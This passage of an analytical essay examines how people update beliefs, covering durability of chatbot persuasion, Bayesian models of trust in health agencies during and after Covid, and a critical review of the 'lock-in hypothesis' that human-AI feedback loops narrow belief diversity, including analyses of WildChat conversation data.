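Under Bayes' rule, the effect of good evidence should last, because evidence doesn't become weaker with time. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reasonably took the two-month result as a sign that participants had seriously considered the AI's arguments. But a belief can also last because the person has stopped listening to the other side, or because nothing has happened to test it.

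Suppose two parents are each 80% confident that phone bans raise marks. A chatbot talks both of them down to 60%, and in a survey two months later both still say 60%. Then a new study reports results that are three times as probable if bans work as if they don't. One parent gives the study full weight and rises to 82%. The other, who would have given it full weight before talking to the chatbot, gives it half weight and rises only to 72%. The chatbot entrenched only the second parent's new doubts, but the survey could not show this because both parents gave the same answer.

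Fading is just as hard to interpret. The AI's effect in the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues may have shrunk because people forgot the arguments, or because they came across good arguments for the other side and revised their views, as a responsive person should. A third explanation is that people never changed their minds and only gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this can't explain an effect still detectable months later, but it could explain some of the fading.

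The measured effect of a persuasive dialogue can even grow after it ends. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people discussed moral questions with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgments. Their average score on an index of movement toward the chatbot's position was 0.09 immediately afterwards and 0.16 two weeks later. With so few participants, the increase may be noise, or people may have kept thinking about the questions. Neither explanation would mean that they had become unwilling to reconsider their judgments.

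Only a later challenge can separate these cases, and varying the order of the arguments may help reveal entrenchment. Under Bayes' rule, likelihood ratios multiply, so the same two sets of arguments should leave a person with the same belief whichever set comes first. If the first conversation entrenches people, the side that speaks first will keep an advantage. Forgetting instead favours the side that spoke last. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested bunking followed by correction, but not debunking followed by a case for the theory, and they left no gap between the two conversations.

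### Learning an answer without learning to judge

A chatbot might also affect how people evaluate later claims, whether or not it changes their belief about the one discussed. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested conversations meant to make people more aware that they could be wrong. Among 400 participants, these conversations raised intellectual humility scores by about 0.4 SD compared with a control group, and the difference was just as large 14 days later. These scores are closer to a measure of responsiveness to evidence than a rating of any single belief is, but someone can score higher for humility and still give unwelcome evidence no more weight than before.

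In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) measured people's judgment directly. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, and discussed them with a chatbot that searched the web and argued for the right answer. They also judged new items without help before and after their sessions with the AI.

Accuracy rose by 21% on average with the chatbot's help. But when people judged new items alone after a session, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start, mainly because they got worse at spotting fakes. People who come to rely on a chatbot in this way could look very responsive to evidence when the chatbot assesses it for them, and much less responsive when they have to assess it themselves.

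However, the study is better evidence that people learned no lasting skill than that they lost one. When they judged new items before a session, their accuracy did not change significantly over the month, though a real loss of skill should have appeared there too. The decline in the after-session test may partly reflect tiredness, since people took it after discussing several items with the chatbot, for up to nine rounds each.

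## What Covid showed about trust and updating

During the Covid pandemic, some people refused to accept many things that health authorities told the public. Some of them may have been reasoning correctly about a source they distrusted rather than being stubborn. Ruth reasoned this way when she suspected whoever compiled the exam results.

### One announcement, three conclusions

Suppose a health agency announces that a new vaccine is safe. Asha, Ben and Luis had each thought there was a 50% chance that the vaccine was safe, but they disagree about how often the agency gets such questions right. If a person thinks the agency is right with probability r, whether or not the vaccine is safe, then the announcement has a likelihood ratio of r / (1 − r) for that person.

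| | Thinks the agency is right | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the vaccine is safe, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 90% of the time | 9 | 90% |
| Ben | 50% of the time | 1 | 50% |
| Luis | 40% of the time | 0.67 | 40% |

All three reasoned correctly. Ben's belief stayed the same because he thinks the agency is no more accurate than a coin toss. Luis found the agency's claim less likely after the announcement, which a researcher might record as a backfire effect.

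Luis must think the agency is worse than careless. If he thought it called every vaccine safe, he would learn nothing from the announcement and stay at 50%, like Ben. To end at 40%, he has to think the agency is more likely to call a vaccine safe when it isn't than when it is, perhaps because it mainly reassures people when it has something to hide. His opinion of the agency may be foolish, but his conclusion follows from it.

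Ben also differs from Dana, who gave evidence half its proper weight whoever it came from. If Ben's doctor tells him the vaccine is safe, and he thinks she is right 90% of the time, he will be 90% confident that it is. A study that showed him only the agency's announcement would not detect this difference.

### How disagreement breeds distrust

Most people don't know a health agency's record, so they judge it partly by whether it says things they already believe. This is reasonable up to a point, but it means that disagreeing with the agency on one question can make people trust it less on others.

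Suppose a supporter of the vaccine is 90% confident that it is safe, and a sceptic is 10% confident. Both think there is an even chance that the agency is expert and right 90% of the time, or guessing and right half the time. The agency then announces that the vaccine is safe.

| | Supporter | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the vaccine is safe | 90% → 95% | 10% → 21% |
| Belief that the agency is expert | 50% → 62% | 50% → 26% |
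| Belief in a second, unrelated claim after the agency endorses it | 50% → 75% | 50% → 61% |

The sceptic moves towards the agency's view of the vaccine, but he also trusts the agency less, because if he is right, an expert agency would probably have announced something different. When the agency endorses a claim that neither he nor the supporter had an opinion about, he gives the endorsement less weight than the supporter does.

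O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, simulated a whole community that treats disagreement as a sign of unreliability. Groups of 2 to 20 scientists try to find out whether a new method, B, works better than an old one that succeeds half the time. B really is better. In each round, the scientists who think B is probably better test it, and everyone sees all the results. But each scientist doubts a colleague's report more the further apart their beliefs are:

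new belief = t × (belief if the report is true) + (1 − t) × (belief if the report is false)

t = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − p).

Here t is her confidence that the report is true, p is the probability she gave that result before hearing the report, and d is the distance between the two scientists' beliefs. The multiplier m sets how quickly distrust grows with d. When m × d reaches 1, t equals p, and the report has no effect on her. With m at 2, this happens once the two scientists' beliefs are 50 percentage points apart.

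In one example, a scientist who is 60% confident in B tests it ten times and gets seven successes, which raises his confidence to 88%. A colleague who started at 30% partly distrusts him, so his results raise her confidence only to 45%. The gap between them grows from 30 points to 43, and she will trust his next result less. If she had trusted him fully, she would have reached 68%, and the gap would have shrunk to 20 points.

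Without this distrust, every simulated community eventually agreed, usually on the truth. With it, about half of the runs across all settings ended in a permanent split, 40% ended in agreement on the truth, and 10% ended in agreement on the wrong answer. O'Connor and Weatherall caution that these shares depend on the settings they chose. When they let scientists treat a distant colleague's results as evidence for the opposite, as Luis does, splits became slightly more common and more scientists generally ended up wrong.

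Every scientist in the simulation is honest and equally competent, so distrust can only do harm. Real sources sometimes deserve distrust, and O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of the research committee that American tobacco companies set up in 1954, which selectively shared misleading results. In a related model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, a community with a biased member does better when the others can learn to trust him less.

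*Rational Irrationality* (John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky, 2016) looked for a similar pattern in real people's beliefs about climate change. It used a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked beliefs in which evidence about one changes the others. The network connected support for free markets, trust in climate scientists, belief that humans are warming the climate, and evidence that scientists agree about this.

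Their illustrative figures show how one fact can push people in opposite directions. Someone who trusts climate scientists puts the chance that they would agree that humans are warming the climate at 90% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, so their agreement counts 9 to 1 in favour. Someone who distrusts them might put the chances at 10% and 50%, because she thinks scientists are more likely to unite behind the claim if it is false. For her, their agreement counts 5 to 1 against.

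In an experiment with 325 Americans and 400 Australians, Cook and Lewandowsky told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Those participants put scientific agreement at 91% on average, compared with 57% among the others. In Australia, the message increased acceptance of human-caused warming most among supporters of free markets, but in the United States, the strongest supporters of free markets accepted it less after reading the message. In the fitted model, this decrease resulted from active distrust of climate scientists among a small number of conservatives.

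The evidence for this reversal is thin, though. The difference between the two countries in the message's effect on acceptance of human-caused warming fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060). Cook and Lewandowsky also compared people who had read the message with others who hadn't, so they did not observe anyone changing their mind. Larger studies have rarely found backfire, so the model is more convincing as an account of how distrust could cause it than as proof that it did.

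### How far trust fell

Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024) ran the largest American study of trust in medicine during the pandemic, *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Across 24 online surveys with 443,455 people in total, the share who trusted doctors and hospitals "a lot" fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024.

Most people kept at least some trust in doctors and hospitals. In the surveys from spring and summer 2023, 42% trusted them a lot, 47% had some trust, and 11% had little or none. April 2020 was also an unusual starting point. Perlis and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans who rated doctors' ethics highly rose from 65% in 2019 to 77% in 2020, so part of the later decline reversed that rise. But by 2023, the Gallup rating was well below its pre-pandemic level.

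The surveys have other weaknesses. Participants came from commercial online panels instead of a random sample. Until August 2022 the question was about trust to handle the coronavirus outbreak, and after that it was about trust to do what is right in general. Answers to the two versions correlated at 0.76 among the 4,001 people who answered both. Trust was falling both before and after the change.

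Trust in scientists fell less and recovered slightly. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,111 Americans in October 2025 for its report *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* and found that 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 87% in April 2020. Nearly all the change was among Republicans, whose confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and then levelled off.

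*The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) reports that the share of people in Britain who trust science "a lot" fell from 63% in 2020 to 34% in a survey published in April 2026, though 84% still had at least some trust. In China, by contrast, a large study cited by Perlis and colleagues found that trust in doctors rose markedly during the pandemic, from a low starting point, while the government was presenting doctors as leaders of the fight against the virus.

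The most recent change has been in trust in American health agencies. The health research organisation KFF (2026) has asked people how much they trust the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The 2020 question was about the coronavirus, and the later ones were about vaccines. The table combines KFF's figures with those in CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* and the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust*.

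| Trust in the CDC | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | About 85% | 90% |
| September 2023 | 88% | About 40% |
| April 2025 | About 70% | 51% |
| January 2026 | 55% | 43% |

The second Trump administration took office in January 2025 and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a critic of vaccines, health secretary. Between the 2023 and 2025 polls, Democrats' trust fell and Republicans' trust rose. Trust in vaccine information from the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, also fell among Democrats, from 86% to 67%, and rose among Republicans, from 42% to 52% (WYDaily, 2025).

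Levels of trust depend heavily on the question. *One Year In* (2026), a March 2026 poll of 2,205 adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, asked about the CDC's health recommendations in general. Trust had dropped from 77% to 50% in a year. It had dropped from 92% to 34% among Democrats and risen slightly from 63% to 67% among Republicans, according to the de Beaumont Foundation's *Trust in CDC falls*. Republicans were therefore much more trusting than Democrats in this poll, although they were less trusting in KFF's January poll. One possible reason is that this poll's question also covered subjects other than vaccines.

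### Mistakes or politics?

People should trust an institution less after it makes a mistake, and how much less depends on how sure it sounded. Suppose a woman is 90% confident that an agency is expert. When an expert agency says it is certain, it is wrong 1% of the time, while a poor agency is wrong 40% of the time. If the agency says it is certain and is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 40, and her confidence that it is expert should fall to 18%. If the agency had said it was 80% sure, an expert one would have been wrong 20% of the time and a poor one still 40%. The ratio would then be 1 to 2, and her confidence should fall only to 82%.

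Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a specialist in science communication, told Pearson that some trust was lost in this way during the pandemic because scientists failed to say that their conclusions might change. An agency that has lost trust can't easily regain it with further announcements, because people give them little weight. It needs to make claims that people can check for themselves or through someone they still trust.

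The surveys contain both the fall in trust across political views expected if people were reacting to visible mistakes, and the reversal after a change of government expected if they trusted whichever institutions their party controlled. Trust in doctors and hospitals fell in every age, sex, racial and income group that Perlis and colleagues examined. The CDC figures fit the political explanation better, because Republicans' trust rose and Democrats' fell after the same change of government.

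Party alone cannot explain the decline in trust in doctors. In the 2023 surveys, about 51% of Democrats, 39% of Republicans and 36% of independents and others trusted doctors a lot, based on unweighted counts. Perlis and colleagues also used a language model to sort the reasons given by 200 people with little or no trust. It classified 35% of the answers as concerns about money coming before patients, 27.5% as concerns about poor care or negligence, and 13.5% as concerns about outside influences and agendas, the theme closest to politics. Many of these complaints could have been made before Covid.

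Opposite movements in trust also don't prove that people were thinking like partisans. Under its new leaders, the CDC recommends vaccinating all children against 11 diseases, down from 17. Someone confident that the old schedule was right should conclude that the agency has become less reliable, by the same reasoning as the vaccine sceptic above. In the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, 68% of people thought leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on health recommendations. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* reports that people also distinguish between an agency's scientists and the officials in charge of them.

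Mistakes and politics can also combine to lower trust. Politicians draw their supporters' attention to some errors and away from others, and rules such as business closures hurt some groups more than others. A decline in trust confined to Republicans could therefore still have begun with a mistake by the authorities.

Party membership also changes. James Druckman, a political scientist, told Pearson that religious people, who have long trusted science less, have moved towards the Republicans, while graduates have moved towards the Democrats. If, for example, 85 of 100 Republicans trust scientists, and ten of those 85 are replaced by people who don't, the party's figure falls to 75% without anybody changing their mind. But this movement has taken decades, so it probably explains little of a 22-point fall in 20 months.

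Some of the decline had little to do with science. Between 2020 and 2023, Americans lost confidence in all eight groups that Pew asked about, including police officers, business leaders and elected officials. To separate these causes, researchers would need to question the same people, rather than different people in each poll, before and after a particular mistake and before and after a change of government.

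### Whether distrustful people revised their beliefs less

Falling trust doesn't show how people responded to new information about Covid. Perlis and colleagues came closer to measuring that response by looking at unvaccinated people who answered two consecutive surveys. High trust in doctors and hospitals at the first survey was associated with greater odds of being vaccinated by the second. Adjusted for age, income and other characteristics, the odds were 1.9 times as high in January 2021 and 4.4 times as high in August 2022.

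Measuring trust first makes it less likely that people were adjusting their trust to fit a decision they had already made. But a person with high trust may have wanted the vaccine from the start and been waiting for an appointment, without revising any belief. By August 2022, those still unvaccinated were also an unusual group. In a separate analysis of the 2023 surveys, the link between trust and vaccination hardly changed when the researchers accounted for party. It became much weaker, but didn't disappear, when they accounted for trust in scientists and in people generally.

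People can also lose trust in a source and still believe what it used to say. While trust in the CDC fell by 27 points in the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, the share of people who considered childhood vaccines "very safe" fell by only 6 points, from 63% to 57%. That share was 54% in 2019 and peaked at 70% in 2022, when trust in doctors was already falling. Someone who believes in vaccines and stops trusting an agency led by vaccine critics has a reason to keep believing in vaccines when the agency casts doubt on them.

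People can lose trust in one source and still trust others. Rozansky (2026), in *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High*, reports that Americans remained confident in their own doctors and other providers while their confidence in national health institutions declined. In the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, 70% trusted the recommendations of their local health agency, 20 percentage points more than trusted the CDC's. Many people who disregard a federal announcement might therefore respond to the same information from their own doctor or local health agency.

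### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

AI systems may be entering the same kind of political dispute. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) point out in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* that President Trump has called AI "woke", while some on the left are urging people to give up ChatGPT because of political donations by AI companies and their executives. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested how such disputes affect what people learn from a chatbot.

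The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with GPT-4.1, which was told to argue for the economists' view without making anything up. Beforehand, some read nothing about bias, some read a general warning that AI can be biased, and others read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump.

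| What people read first | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in the chatbot's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| ChatGPT's training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% (margin of error 9–35%) |
| The same, plus facts and a photograph of Altman | 0.86 | 28% (margin of error 16–40%) |

The general warning made no detectable difference. The strongest warning reduced the share of people who completely abandoned the mistaken belief, from 34.4% to 22.1%. Its effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, although the two groups read that the same chatbot leaned in opposite political directions. ChatGPT's actual political leaning therefore can't explain why people became less receptive.

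The strongest warning may have reduced the chatbot's effect by somewhat more than 28%. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who agreed with a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have agreed less when asked again, even without a conversation. If that accounts for 0.2 points of the fall in every group, the chatbot's own effect was 1.0 points without a warning and 0.66 with the strongest one, a reduction of 34%. The study could have measured this fall by including a group that discussed something else.

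People who read the strongest warning wrote longer and more argumentative replies. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which people defend their party's side. But a careful person also asks an adviser more questions after being told the adviser is biased. The transcripts can't show whether people gave the arguments too little weight or the right amount for a source they now considered unreliable.

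The warning also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots generally, by 0.10 SD, and reduced people's willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions by 0.20 SD. Someone who reacts this way will encounter fewer opposing arguments and give less weight to those she does hear.

Most people who read no warning did not yet have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against them. If people come to see particular chatbots as partisan, as they already see many news outlets, experiments done before that change may overstate how well chatbots can correct beliefs.

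### Measuring trust alongside belief

The usual survey questions about trust don't measure how reliable people think a source is. Perlis and colleagues asked whether doctors and hospitals can be trusted "to do what is right", and Pew asks whether scientists act in the public's best interests. A person can think that scientists mean well but are often wrong.

Two more specific questions would give a likelihood ratio. How likely is the agency to call this vaccine safe if it is safe, and how likely if it is unsafe? Suppose one woman answers 80% and 60%, and another answers 90% and 10%. Both start out 50% confident that the vaccine is safe, and both rise to 57% after the agency says it is. The first woman's update matches her answers. The second woman's answers imply that she should have risen to 90%, so she has disregarded most of what she considers strong evidence.

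Researchers need to ask these questions before they show people the evidence. An unwelcome announcement lowered the vaccine sceptic's trust in the agency from 50% to 26%, so asking him only afterwards would not have shown how much he distrusted it before. After seeing the evidence, people may also call a source unreliable to justify keeping a belief.

Another check is to vary the source of the evidence. Researchers could randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, and later show everyone the same finding, randomly attributed to a source they had said they trusted or distrusted. If chatbot users gave less weight than non-users only to the distrusted source, the chatbot would probably have deepened a particular distrust. If they also gave less weight to the trusted source, while rating it just as reliable as non-users did, that would be much better evidence of entrenchment.

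## Looking for lost diversity in chat logs

People can end up trusting a chatbot that got its opinions from them. Companies train chatbots partly on what people write, people ask the chatbots for advice, and some of what they write next helps train later versions. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will eventually make whole populations converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. In what they call lock-in, one set of beliefs stays dominant while the alternatives shrink or disappear.

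The case for the lock-in hypothesis rests on a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations. The model gives the clearest explanation of how lock-in could happen, but only the analysis of real conversations could show that it is happening.

### Counting the same evidence again and again

Suppose 100 parents have each seen what a phone ban did at one school. An AI system learns from all of them but discounts each report to 11% of its stated strength, so it has 11 schools' worth of evidence. Each parent then asks the AI and also discounts its answer to 11%, which adds 1.21 schools' worth of evidence to what she saw at her own school.

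So far this is useful, because nearly all of it comes from other parents' schools. But the AI then learns from the parents again and treats their firmer opinions as if they had visited more schools. The parents then treat the AI's firmer answer as new evidence. No one has visited any more schools, yet each round adds 1.21 times as much apparent evidence as the last. The table shows how many schools' worth of evidence each parent thinks she has.

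| Each side discounts the other to | After 1 loop | After 10 loops | After 50 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.8 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 11% | 2.2 | 34 | 79,000 |

At 9%, each echo is smaller than the one before, so the total levels off, but at 11% the total grows without limit. After 16 loops, each parent thinks she has more evidence than all 100 parents have together.

The model that Qiu and colleagues built also gives people new evidence in every round. People try to estimate an unknown number, μ, and each takes a fresh measurement of it with some random error. A person's private belief is the average of her own measurements. Her aggregate belief also includes what she has heard from the AI. If p is the certainty that people's own measurements justify, and q is the certainty of their aggregate beliefs, then

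q (next round) = p (next round) + W × q (this round).

W is the trust matrix, a table of how much each party counts what each of the others believes:

| | AI | Person 1 | Person 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | … |
| Person 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … |
| Person 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … |

The AI trusts each person to the degree λ₁, and each person trusts the AI to the degree λ₂. A value of 1 means taking the other side's stated certainty at face value. The zeros mean that people hear from each other only through the AI. Whether echoes grow or fade depends on the spectral radius of W, which is the factor by which repeated multiplication by W eventually enlarges a quantity at each step. Here it is the square root of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N counts the people and the AI together, so beliefs lock in when

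(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and one AI, N is 101, and trust of 0.11 each way gives 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21.

The theorem has a slip in its notation. As printed, it means that above this threshold a person's private average has no chance of converging on the truth. That can't be right, because what the AI tells her doesn't affect her own measurements, and their average must approach μ as they accumulate. The conclusion does hold for the aggregate belief, which is what the proof in the appendix covers.

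Even so, "no chance of converging on the truth" overstates the problem, because it counts a belief as false even if it is only slightly off. The model's equations also give the size of the error. In the example with 101 agents, if the AI takes no measurements of its own, people's beliefs settle close to a weighted average of everyone's measurements, in which each round counts about 9% less than the one before. That is about as accurate as an equally weighted average of the first 21 rounds, or 2,100 measurements. But by round 100, each person is as certain as someone with about 750,000 measurements should be, although the whole group has taken only 10,000.

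The greater danger comes later, if the world changes or better evidence arrives, because a new measurement has almost no effect against 750,000 imaginary ones. People in the model resemble Omar more than Dana, because they give new evidence its full weight, but it can't outweigh the certainty they gained by counting old evidence many times. Learning where the AI got its opinions might help them revise their beliefs, but it wouldn't help someone who had stopped listening to evidence.

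### How realistic is the loop?

Lock-in occurs in this model only if each person keeps assuming that the AI hasn't learned from her, and the AI keeps treating people's opinions as if it had never influenced them. Qiu and colleagues think this is roughly what happens in practice, since developers treat users' preferences as an independent source of truth and users see chatbots as neutral third parties. They also name forces that would counter lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, but leave open how strong these are.

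A population may not reach the threshold easily even when N is in the millions. Qiu and colleagues note that people trust each member of a group less as the group grows. A poll of 5 million strangers, for example, may sway someone less than a talk with five friends.

They also argue that personalized chatbots would only replace one big echo chamber with many small ones. But by their own condition, lock-in is much harder in a small one. With one person and one AI, it requires λ₁λ₂ to exceed 1, so at least one of them must trust the other more than itself.

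*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less gloomy conclusion with a different model. Each person starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages her opinion with her acquaintances' opinions and the AI's output. The AI keeps updating its output towards a weighted average of people's current opinions. Everyone ends up agreeing, with or without the AI, so the important outcome is how close the shared opinion comes to the average of all the original evidence.

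Whether weighting people's opinions in the training data can help depends on how fast the AI updates. Members of a majority who mostly listen to each other already have too much influence, and an AI that updates quickly feeds their opinions back to everybody. No weighting then reliably improves on having no AI across a range of plausible social networks. If the AI updates slowly enough, some weightings do. Separate AI systems for particular communities or topics improve learning in every network Acemoglu and colleagues consider, but replacing them with one global system makes people less accurate on at least one topic.

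People in this second model have no degree of certainty and receive no evidence after the start, so the model can't represent resistance to new evidence. But it suggests that a loop between people and AI can help or harm depending on how developers build it.

### A hundred copies of one model

To see what lock-in might look like in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, simulate 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people held opinions from four r/ChangeMyView posts about the quality of public debate since 2016, population decline, a US Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from that court earlier. In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and used them to form its own. The simulated people, who believed the authority was an expert, then updated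 theirs.

A larger model rated every opinion from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. On all four topics the group converged near one end, at about 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions about Ginsburg started clustered at both ends, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9. The pattern held in eight runs.

The instructions may explain some of this, because they required the simulated people to answer in fewer than ten words, take an unambiguous stance and avoid calling the issue complex, which leaves little room for a moderate opinion. All 100 were also copies of one model and probably shared its leanings, so they might have drifted the same way without any loop. A comparison with an authority that hadn't learned from the group would help separate these explanations.

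The simulation also never gave anyone new evidence, so it couldn't show whether a good argument would have broken up the agreement it produced. Qiu and colleagues accept this point and want future simulations to include new evidence alongside the authority, because lock-in requires people to have trouble taking in such evidence.

### Measuring the spread of ideas in real chats

The third part of the case uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models. The version that Qiu and colleagues analysed has 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year, starting in the spring of 2023. They removed about 98,000 conversations whose opening text matched more than 75 others, since most of these came from software rather than people.

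An AI model listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "meditation", for a total of 5.4 million. A clustering program arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts nested inside increasingly broad groups. The main tests used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion, about 2.5% of the total.

Qiu and colleagues then measured what they call lineage diversity. They take two concepts at random from users' messages, find the smallest branch of the tree that contains both, and divide the size of the whole tree by the size of that branch. Closely related concepts share a small branch, so their ratio is large. The score is

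diversity = 1 − log (average ratio) / log (size of tree).

The score is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. If the tree has a million concepts and "abortion" and "euthanasia" share a branch of 1,000, that pair's ratio is 1,000. If every pair had that ratio, the score would be 0.5.

This measure is very sensitive to repetition. Suppose 999 pairs out of 1,000 are completely unrelated and the last pair is the same concept twice. The average ratio is then about 1,000, so the score is again 0.5. A few people who keep returning to one subject could therefore lower the overall score. Some of the other measures that Qiu and colleagues used as checks, such as how evenly messages spread over broad topics, are less sensitive to repetition.

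They tested the predictions that diversity falls over time and that it starts falling faster when a new version of GPT, which has learned from more recent human data, replaces an old one. For the second prediction, they used a regression kink design. They fitted one curve to diversity before the switch and another after it, then tested whether the slope changed abruptly where the curves met. Gradual influences, such as more students discovering ChatGPT, shouldn't produce a sharp bend on that date.

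| | Main measure | Five other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over time, GPT-4 | Fell | Broadly the same |
| Trend over time, GPT-3.5 | Rose | Two rose, two fell, one unclear |
| Switch to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 | Turned down | Broadly the same |
| Switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-4 | Turned down | Broadly the same |
| Switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 | Turned down | One turned down, three could be chance, one turned up (p = 0.06) |

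The first prediction therefore held for GPT-4 but failed on the main measure for GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have divided their tasks between the stronger and the weaker model, but they don't think this explains why the trends differ so much for moral and political concepts. The second prediction held up better, but the evidence for it comes from only three dates.

They also looked at heavy users individually, using 181 to 272 people for each measure. After adjustment for the date, the user's identity, language and other characteristics, each additional version switch was associated with lower diversity on all six measures. Two of the six estimates were statistically significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.030), and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The shared direction is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because all six measures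 describe largely the same conversations. Neither significant result would remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests.

A separate exploratory analysis also gave mixed results. Diversity tended to fall with use among the heaviest users and to rise with use among lighter ones. Qiu and colleagues suspect that light users who found the chatbot unhelpful stopped using it.

Even a real bend at a version switch could have several explanations. A new version may write longer answers, refuse different requests or be better at programming, and any of these could change what people type next. Researchers could attribute the bend to the loop only if they knew that the new version had learned users' opinions and was repeating them back. OpenAI's training data isn't public, so nobody outside the company can check. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They acknowledge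 that they haven't ruled out every other influence and aren't sure why diversity dropped.

### New users and new tasks

Message diversity can also fall when no one changes what they ask about. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about 100 different subjects. If they keep asking about those subjects but 50 students join them who all need help with the same novel, the messages become less diverse overall.

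Later work suggests this is a serious problem. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Across the whole population, messages became longer and tasks more complex, mainly because newcomers had different habits from earlier users. Changes in the population were about three times as large as changes within individuals.

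Hicke and Tomlinson also examined a larger version of WildChat and found that between the spring of 2023 and September 2024, requests to generate text rose from 23% to 55% of tasks, while simple factual questions fell from 32% to 17%. A shift that large could easily alter the mix of concepts in people's messages. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resemble Copilot's most active users much more than its typical ones, although Qiu and colleagues describe WildChat as free of self-selection bias. We may therefore learn little from WildChat about the population whose beliefs are supposed to lock in.

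Following individuals avoids the problem of newcomers, but the results still conflict:

| | Who | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Copilot users | 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | WildChat users with low or middling activity | More kinds of task and subject |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | The most active WildChat users | No significant change |

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, also found that people's conversations broadened. They collected the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who had obtained them under European data protection law. The range of subjects each person discussed rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025 on a standard diversity index. If they used natural logarithms, this is like going from fewer than three equally common subjects to between five and six. Each person had at least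 100 conversations, so the sample doesn't represent people who tried ChatGPT and gave up. But these histories are long enough to show change over time, whereas nearly 95% of users in the larger version of WildChat have only one conversation, according to Karnam and colleagues.

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied how 7,955 WildChat users worded their requests. Most people settled into a few habitual phrasings within a handful of sessions, which looks like getting stuck on a small scale. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again. Zhu and colleagues make no causal claim, and moving to a more powerful model isn't the same as receiving an update to the old one. Still, the finding suggests that a new model can loosen habits as well as narrow them.

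None of these studies repeats the lock-in test, and wider interests don't refute lock-in. If everyone who once used ChatGPT only for programming also starts asking about health and money, each person's range of topics grows while people become more alike. Qiu and colleagues are mainly concerned with diversity between people.

### Subjects are not opinions

A more basic difficulty is that the concept tree records what people talk about, not what they think. If one user asks a chatbot why phone bans work and another asks why they fail, the lineage measure rates their messages as almost identical because both mention phones, bans and schools, even though the users disagree. It could also rate two people with the same politics as very different if one asks about taxes and the other about prayer.

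Even a direct measure of the diversity of opinion wouldn't show whether beliefs had become harder to revise, because people who agree may still respond to evidence. In the twentieth century, diversity of opinion about whether smoking causes cancer fell sharply because people responded to evidence. A chatbot that spread accurate information about a new question would reduce diversity in the same way. The Martingale Score at least uses probabilities that change during reasoning, whereas lineage diversity doesn't measure beliefs, evidence or updating. Qiu and colleagues treat falling diversity as an early sign of lock-in, but it could equally be an early sign that people are learning something, or that chatbot use has changed because the school holidays have ended.

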